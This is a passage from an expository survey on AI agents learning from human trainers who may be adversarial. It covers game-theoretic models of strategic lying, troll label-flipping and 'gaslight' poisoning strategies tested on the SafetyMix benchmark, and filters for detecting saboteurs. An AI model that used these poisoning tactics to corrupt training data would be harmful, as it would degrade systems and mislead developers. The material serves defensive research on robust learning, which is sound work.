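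- *Lie at once.* The enemy gains 1 in the first round, but the agent now knows that the adviser is an enemy. It ignores the second report and picks 0.5, which gives the enemy 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The total is 2.25.
- *Wait.* The enemy gains nothing in the first round and 5 × 0.8² = 3.2 in the second.

Waiting is better, as the agent expected. It remains better as long as 0.64w is more than 1 + 0.25w, where w is now the second stake, so w must be above about 2.6. If both stakes are 1, the enemy lies at once about 83 per cent of the time in equilibrium, where each side does as well as it can given what the other does. If the second stake is below 0.8, the enemy always lies in the first round.

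When an enemy waits until the second round to lie, friends and enemies both tell the truth in the first, so the agent's probability that the adviser is a friend should stay at 80 per cent. An agent that wrongly assumed enemies lie half the time would raise it to 89 per cent. It would then put the chance of a lie in the second round at under 6 per cent, when the true chance is 20 per cent.

### How people play the game

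Ettinger and Jehiel had people play a version with twenty rounds, in which the fifth counted five times as much as each of the others. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's answers were from the truth. After every round, receivers learned whether the message was true.

About 27 per cent of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. A sender who lied at random half the time would produce that pattern with a probability of only about 3 per cent. Receivers trusted these senders too much in the fifth round, and lost more to them than to other human senders. In the 2021 version of the paper, Ettinger and Jehiel report that most receivers were no more cautious in the important fifth round if they had not yet caught the sender in a lie.

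In equilibrium, more senders should use this tactic when the key round matters more or when there are more truthful machines. Neither change made much difference in the experiment. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that about three-quarters of the players reasoned more crudely. Such receivers assume that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every round. They start with a 20 per cent belief that the sender is a machine, and each true message halves the odds that the sender is human. After four true messages, they are 80 per cent sure of a machine and put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10 per cent.

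A learner that keeps one consistency score for each trainer similarly gives credit for every true answer, even when little was at stake. Crowd workers who hide their intent to deceive exploit this mistake.

The theory of crude reasoning did not fit one result well. When the game ended right after the important round, only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic, although the later rounds should not have affected their decision. To explain this, Ettinger and Jehiel had to assume that many more of the senders were crude reasoners.

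The kind of enemy Sobel describes also limits what a learner can gain by reversing feedback. Once the receiver has caught an enemy lying, the enemy's best strategy is to tell the truth at random half the time, which makes the messages uninformative. The lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024) state the general result that if one side's gain is always the other's loss, both do only as well as they would with meaningless messages. An enemy who notices the reversal will therefore stop giving reliably wrong answers. If a trainer keeps giving them after the agent has visibly started reversing them, confusion becomes a more likely explanation.

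### Honest error as cover

In these games a single lie exposes the enemy, because friends never make mistakes. Bénabou and Laroque drop that assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), a study of insiders and financial "gurus" who can profit by misleading investors. Even an honest guru's information is sometimes wrong, so investors can't tell whether a false forecast was a lie. Bénabou and Laroque conclude that insiders and gurus can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

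Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a trainer is a friend, and friends are wrong 10 per cent of the time. An enemy is equally well informed, but lies with probability q by reporting the opposite of what they believe. Some of those lies turn out to be true by accident, so the enemy's reports are false with probability

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If enemies lie half the time, half of their reports are false. After one false report, the probability that the trainer is a friend is

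(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

If enemies lie only one time in twenty, 14 per cent of their reports are false, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.87 that the adviser is a friend. If friends never made mistakes, one false report would reduce that probability to zero.

An enemy who rarely lies can also regain trust quickly, because eight true reports are enough to bring the agent's belief that the adviser is a friend back above 90 per cent. An agent that knew the enemy's exact lying rate would need about 550 reports, on average, for this belief to fall from 90 to 10 per cent, and the enemy would have lied about 27 times by then. If the enemy lied half the time, about nine reports would be enough.

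These figures are for an enemy who lies at random. An agent that knows which questions matter can much more easily detect an enemy who lies only on those. Suppose the enemy always lies on important questions and never on others. The enemy's reports on important questions are then false 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a friend. One false report on an important question lowers the agent's belief that the adviser is a friend from 90 to 50 per cent, and a second lowers it to 10. True reports on unimportant questions don't raise it again, because friends and enemies are equally accurate on those.

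Bénabou and Laroque argue that where people can't easily verify the truth, restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary, a remedy that does not depend on detecting the liar. The equivalent in interactive learning would be to keep trainers who profit from a particular outcome away from the decisions that affect it.

### What the agent would have to know

To use such a model, an agent needs a prior for the trainer's motives. In the example where enemies lie half the time, one false report lowers the probability that the trainer means well from 99 per cent to 95, or from 50 per cent to 17. The values fitted to children don't help to set this prior, because they describe what children expect of people, not how many trainers are hostile. A company might have a rough estimate from experience with its own trainers, but an agent open to the public probably wouldn't.

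The agent also needs information about the stakes. In the small grid world, the advice beside the doorway matters most, but an agent that has never reached the goal lacks that information, while the trainer usually has it. An agent that learns from preference labels has a worse problem, since its estimate of the stakes comes from the same labels it is trying to judge. The designer can sometimes supply the information, for example by marking actions that would be hard or impossible to undo.

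Finally, the agent has to find out which reports were false. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers learned this after every round. An agent that always obeys may never find out unless returns or check questions expose the false advice.

### One record, several motives

The main objection to these models is that the inferred motive depends on the assumed strategy. Suppose an agent starts 90 per cent sure that a trainer is a friend, and friends are wrong 10 per cent of the time. The trainer gives 20 true reports on unimportant questions, then a false one on an important question. The table shows the agent's belief at that point, and after a second false report on an important question, under different assumptions about how enemies behave.

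| Assumed behaviour of enemies | Belief in a friend | After a second false report |
|---|---|---|
| Lie half the time, at random | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Lie one time in twenty, at random | 94% | 92% |
| Lie on every important question and no others | 50% | 10% |

An agent that made the first assumption would be almost certain that this trainer meant well, while one that made the last would have good reason to stop taking the trainer's advice.

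*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows that part of this difficulty lies in the concept of deception. A lie can be identified from the accepted meaning of the message, but deception depends on how the audience interprets the message, and it doesn't require lying. For example, an enemy's early true reports could deceive an agent that treats them as signs of friendship, but not one that expects enemies to begin by telling the truth.

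One reply is to derive the enemy's strategy from the enemy's interests, as in the two-round game, instead of assuming it. But people in the experiment didn't follow the equilibrium, and a game can have several equilibria. In games like these, where sending a message doesn't itself reduce the adviser's payoff, there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores all messages and the adviser has no reason to make them informative.

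In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) notes that Sobel's model and Bénabou and Laroque's model both assume a good adviser tells the truth. He shows that a good adviser may have a reason to lie. If a good financial adviser believes an investor should buy a certain asset, a dishonest adviser with surplus stock to sell would recommend it too. The recommendation therefore makes the good adviser look worse, even if it proves correct.

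An honest adviser cares about its reputation because reputation determines its future influence. Suppose an adviser's information is right 90 per cent of the time in the last round of Morris's game. A recommendation to buy raises the investor's estimate of the probability that the asset is good from 50 to 83 per cent if the investor is 90 per cent sure the adviser is honest, but only to 63 per cent if the investor is 50 per cent sure. An honest adviser who expects more important decisions later may therefore give false advice now. If reputation matters enough to a good adviser, first-round advice conveys no information in any equilibrium.

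An honest trainer might likewise stop criticising a popular move after noticing that the agent distrusts anyone who criticises it. Morris finds that judging advisers by what they say can also make bad advisers more truthful and show the listener whom to trust later. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost honesty depends on the circumstances.

Another reply is to have the agent consider several enemy strategies at once. If it gives equal weight to the three in the table, it puts the probability that the adviser is a friend at 74 per cent after the first false report and 25 per cent after the second. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which kind of enemy it faces, although it could still miss a strategy that isn't on the list.

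The list must also include different kinds of honest error. Suppose one friend in ten has a faulty display that makes them wrong on important questions 90 per cent of the time, as often as an enemy who lies on all of them. If that is the only kind of enemy, the probability that the trainer is a friend settles at about 47 per cent, however many more false reports the trainer gives on those questions.

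Changing which false advice would do harm might separate a mistaken trainer from a liar. If the designer moved the goal to the left-hand column of the grid, the doorway would no longer matter. A trainer whose display showed the doorway as a wall would still make the same mistake there, but a liar would have to start giving false advice near the new goal to do any harm. A liar who recognised the test could keep lying about the doorway to look honestly mistaken, but those lies would no longer keep the agent from the goal.

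## Evidence from real people: trolls, helpers and honest trainers who look hostile

In simulations, the experimenter decides how many trainers are hostile and how they behave, so the results can't show either for real trainers. Studies of real people are fewer, and most are about honest or rude trainers, but they show how often a suspicious record has an innocent explanation.

### Helpers and trolls

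Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how a chatbot could learn from the public when some users try to spoil its training. In their benchmark, SafetyMix, a program learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Crowd workers wrote the messages, but the researchers added the false labels, so the trolls are only partly real. Unlike a reinforcement learner, the program is a supervised classifier trained on a fixed set of labelled messages, so a false label can't change which messages it sees next.

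Each training set has 200 messages, about ten per user. Half of the users are helpers, who label everything correctly, and the other half are trolls of one kind:

- *Standard trolls* flip 80 per cent of their labels.
- *Master trolls* do the same, but with messages that are hard to classify.
- *Lazy trolls* label 80 per cent of their messages at random.
- *Safe trolls* call everything safe, and *unsafe trolls* call everything unsafe.
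- *Gaslight trolls* send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise, and call them safe.

The filters all start by training a model on part of the data and predicting the labels of the rest. One filter removes every example whose label differs from the prediction. Another removes everything from users whose labels differ too often. A combined filter removes the worst users and then the suspicious examples that remain. The last, Soft PURR, gives each example the score

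score = α f + (1 − α) g

where f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets the balance. It removes examples with low scores. The table shows the classifier's error rate after each treatment.

| Users | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Soft PURR | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
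| Standard trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The combined filter did best, or tied for best, against every kind of troll except gaslight trolls. Removing users entirely was too crude by itself, because most trolls label some messages correctly. Even the combined filter removed a lot of good data. Against standard trolls, it caught 83 per cent of the bad examples, but 46 per cent of the examples it removed were good.

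### Why a user's other labels help, and when they don't

If the model predicts the right label 80 per cent of the time, its predictions will differ from 20 per cent of a helper's labels and 68 per cent of a standard troll's. A single mismatch is weak evidence, but flagging anyone with at least five mismatches in ten labels would catch 94 per cent of these trolls and wrongly flag only 3 per cent of helpers.

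The rule works because these trolls lie often. A troll who lied in one message in ten would reach five disagreements only 7 per cent of the time. Soft PURR is also weak against trolls who rarely lie. Suppose α is 0.5, one lie has an f of 0.2, and the troll's other labels average 0.7 because they are true. The lie then scores 0.45. A helper's true label gets the same score if the model wrongly gives it a probability of 0.2, so no threshold can separate the two. The same lie from a standard troll, whose other labels average about 0.38, would score only 0.29.

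The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix are its closest example of targeted corruption, because they lie about only one kind of message. No filter improved on unfiltered training. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so the training data contained nothing to contradict the trolls. That can't be the only reason, because removing whole users eliminated 63 per cent of the gaslight examples and no good ones, yet still led to the highest error rate in the table.

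The researchers also tested Soft PURR on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta. Soft PURR was more accurate than a filter that checked each message separately at finding the messages that crowd workers considered bad. However, these users had not labelled anything, so the test shows that people who send one bad message tend to send others, not that they give false feedback.

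### Rude users can give honest feedback

The chatbot's users could also mark its messages with a thumbs up or down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed this feedback in about 228,000 conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met this definition. Crowd workers then judged a sample of the chatbot's messages. The table shows how many they considered good.

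| User's verdict on the message | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No feedback | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

The two columns look much alike. If the users in adversarial conversations had generally lied, the messages they liked would have been worse than the ones they complained about. Xu and colleagues therefore infer that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations may be genuine. A designer who discarded feedback from everyone who insulted the chatbot would lose a lot of honest feedback and still accept dishonest feedback from polite users.

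Crowd workers approved of more than half of the messages that ordinary users had called nonsensical. A test of agreement with crowd workers would count all those complaints as errors, so a user who made many of them could easily look like a troll.

Removing users who often disagreed with a model's predictions raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7 to 82 per cent. Training on crowd workers' labels instead gave 88.8 per cent, but the test also used their labels as the correct answers, which biases the comparison in their favour.

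### The same step, praised and punished

An honest trainer can contradict themselves on purpose. In the main experiment of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They scored each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and the experimenters compared the scores for the first step of that route.

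| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The dog took the same step each time, but people tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly beforehand and punish it otherwise. Scores after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

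The paper proposes that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which compares it with what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth −10, −4 and −2. A dog that switches to the alright route gains 6 if it used to take the bad one and loses 2 if it used to take the good one. The formula fits people's feedback in those two cases well enough, but it gives zero for a dog that took the alright route all along, and people punished that dog too. Perhaps they were scolding it for failing to improve.

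### How good teaching can look like sabotage

Praise for the alright route lowers a trainer's consistency, C, because that route is not optimal. Suppose a trainer gives a struggling agent 20 right-or-wrong verdicts. Eight are correct, and the other 12 praise moves that are better than the agent's usual ones but not the best. A learner that scored these verdicts against the optimal policy would estimate C at 0.4. Since that is below 0.5, it would treat the trainer's praise as weak evidence that a move was bad.

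If the trainer later criticises the same moves because the agent can now do better, the estimate will recover. But the trainer will then have given opposite feedback on them, as an adaptive attacker might.

Some honest teaching also looks like steering towards the wrong goal. In the same paper, one of the researchers wanted a wheeled robot to drive to a cylinder. The researcher first rewarded the robot for following a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, as animal trainers do with a lure. The early feedback would have seemed to consistently reward the wrong behaviour if judged against the final goal.

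The robot learned this with COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of advantage. TAMER, which treats feedback as a fixed score for each action, failed to learn from the lure. It could also unlearn a correct action after praise. The researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then once for staying still when the cylinder was there too. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier total that TAMER lowered its score for staying still and the robot drove off, a failure that a designer might have blamed on the trainer.

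COACH solves the problem of interpreting feedback but doesn't assess whether the trainer can be trusted. It multiplies each change to the policy by the trainer's feedback, so a saboteur's scores have as much influence as a teacher's.

People may also behave differently because they know they are teaching. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money. Those who knew their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair proposals, even when they could not benefit from the training. A learner trained on these choices would get a distorted record of how people ordinarily choose, even though the people meant well.

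### When most suspects are honest

Because honest trainers are so varied, any test for adversaries will flag some of them. Suppose 2 per cent of trainers are adversarial, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of honest trainers. Out of 1,000 trainers, it flags 18 of the 20 adversaries and 49 of the 980 honest ones. The probability that a flagged trainer is adversarial is therefore

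18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27

so nearly three out of four suspects are innocent. The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of all trainers who are adversarial:

| Adversarial trainers | Flagged trainers who are adversarial |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |

These figures assume that adversaries are easy to catch. If the adversaries lied selectively and the test caught only 10 per cent of them, it would flag 2 adversaries and the same 49 honest trainers, and only 4 per cent of the trainers it flagged would be adversaries.

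In real data, the wrong people do get flagged. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of scoring annotators on two data sets whose creators had already identified the spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who judged whether language was harmful were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered questions about their work were spammers.

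Most spammers answered much like everyone else. The few who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, whereas many filters look for people who answer erratically or disagree with others. The filters therefore often removed honest people with unusual opinions. On the harmful-language data, two of the methods classified annotators slightly better than a rule that trusted everyone, but only if they removed few people. On the survey, no method ever beat that rule. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent of annotators based on their answers alone, and also looking at other evidence, such as the time annotators spent and their answers to test questions.

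*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes reducing these mistakes by modelling groups of annotators who disagree systematically. In simulations, the method could separate their honest disagreement from spam, though not reliably when disagreement was very rare or very common. It also had trouble when few members of a minority had labelled an item.

### How common is deliberate sabotage?

Spammers want to finish quickly, so the number of spammers doesn't show how common adversaries are. Other studies have more directly measured people's willingness to mislead, but none gives a figure that a designer could use for trainers.

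Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Others trained a machine to report for them by choosing one of three sets of examples, and only about half chose the honest set. When participants had to write explicit rules for the machine, about 75 per cent were honest. The researchers think people feel less guilty about cheating when they don't have to spell it out. If so, feedback might tempt people to cheat more than written instructions would, since a trainer can reward a dishonest result without asking for it. But these participants were training a supervised learner to make money for them, and had no wish to damage it.

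Some people will also sabotage a task for money. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) used one task to hire crowd workers to attack another, and roughly a third were willing. That is much higher than the 2 per cent in the example, but these workers were responding to an offer, so the figure doesn't show how many would sabotage a task unprompted.

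Users of recommendation systems often act strategically without any such offer. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), people changed how they used a music service depending on what they had heard about its algorithm. Nearly half said they did something similar on the platforms they normally use. Most of them are probably strategic trainers rather than adversarial ones.

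Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) described a survey of 2,400 office workers and executives, in which 29 per cent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The definition of sabotage was broad, and included refusing to use the company's tools and putting confidential information into unapproved ones. Some respondents had deliberately done poor work to make AI look ineffective. This is closer to what an adversarial trainer does, but the survey had no question about giving false feedback to a learning system.

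The closest experiment with a robot is *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), in which people tried to snatch objects from a robot that was learning to grip them. They were adversaries only because the researchers had asked them to be, and they used force instead of false feedback. Even so, at least one participant stopped using some of the moves that were difficult for the robot, and one user ended up helping it.

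We know of no study that recorded people deliberately giving false feedback to a reinforcement learning agent. Attacks through users' votes have been simulations too, including the one by Hillel and colleagues on language models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) examined a public ranking of chatbots but kept its attacks in a controlled environment. Researchers understandably avoid corrupting working systems, but without data from real attacks, any estimate of the proportion of adversarial trainers in a real group is a guess.

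### What to do with a suspect

Excluding everyone the test flags would remove 49 honest trainers for every 18 adversaries. That is worthwhile only if an adversary does more than 2.7 times as much harm as an honest trainer does good. It might be worthwhile for a robot that could injure someone, but it probably isn't for a chatbot that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, especially if the adversaries are few and clumsy.

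Honest trainers differ from one another, which this calculation leaves out. The filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested tended to remove dissenters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping highly inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A false accusation is also unfair to the trainer, who may lose paid work because of a faulty display or an unpopular opinion.

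An easier first step is to ask the question again, which clears most people who slipped of suspicion, but not those with a lasting misunderstanding. The designer should have trainers answer afresh instead of showing them their old answers to confirm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and people failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, so many would presumably confirm a recorded answer they never gave.

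A second test on different questions is more informative. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, 87 per cent of the trainers who fail both will be adversarial. The second test helps much less if a lasting problem, such as a faulty display, makes the same honest people fail both.

Meanwhile, the learner can reduce a suspect's influence without removing it. Suppose honest trainers are right 90 per cent of the time, and adversaries only 10 per cent of the time on the questions that matter. A flagged trainer with a 27 per cent chance of being adversarial will then be right about 68 per cent of the time. On the log-odds scale used for crowd workers, that trainer's answers should get about a third of the weight of a known honest trainer's.

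Asking trainers why they gave a piece of feedback may be the most useful response. A trainer who praised a poor move might explain that it was better than the last one, and the designer could then check whether the agent had been doing worse before. A saboteur could invent an explanation, but it would have to fit the record of the agent's actions, which the saboteur can't change. Signs of hesitation might also help identify trainers who are merely unsure.
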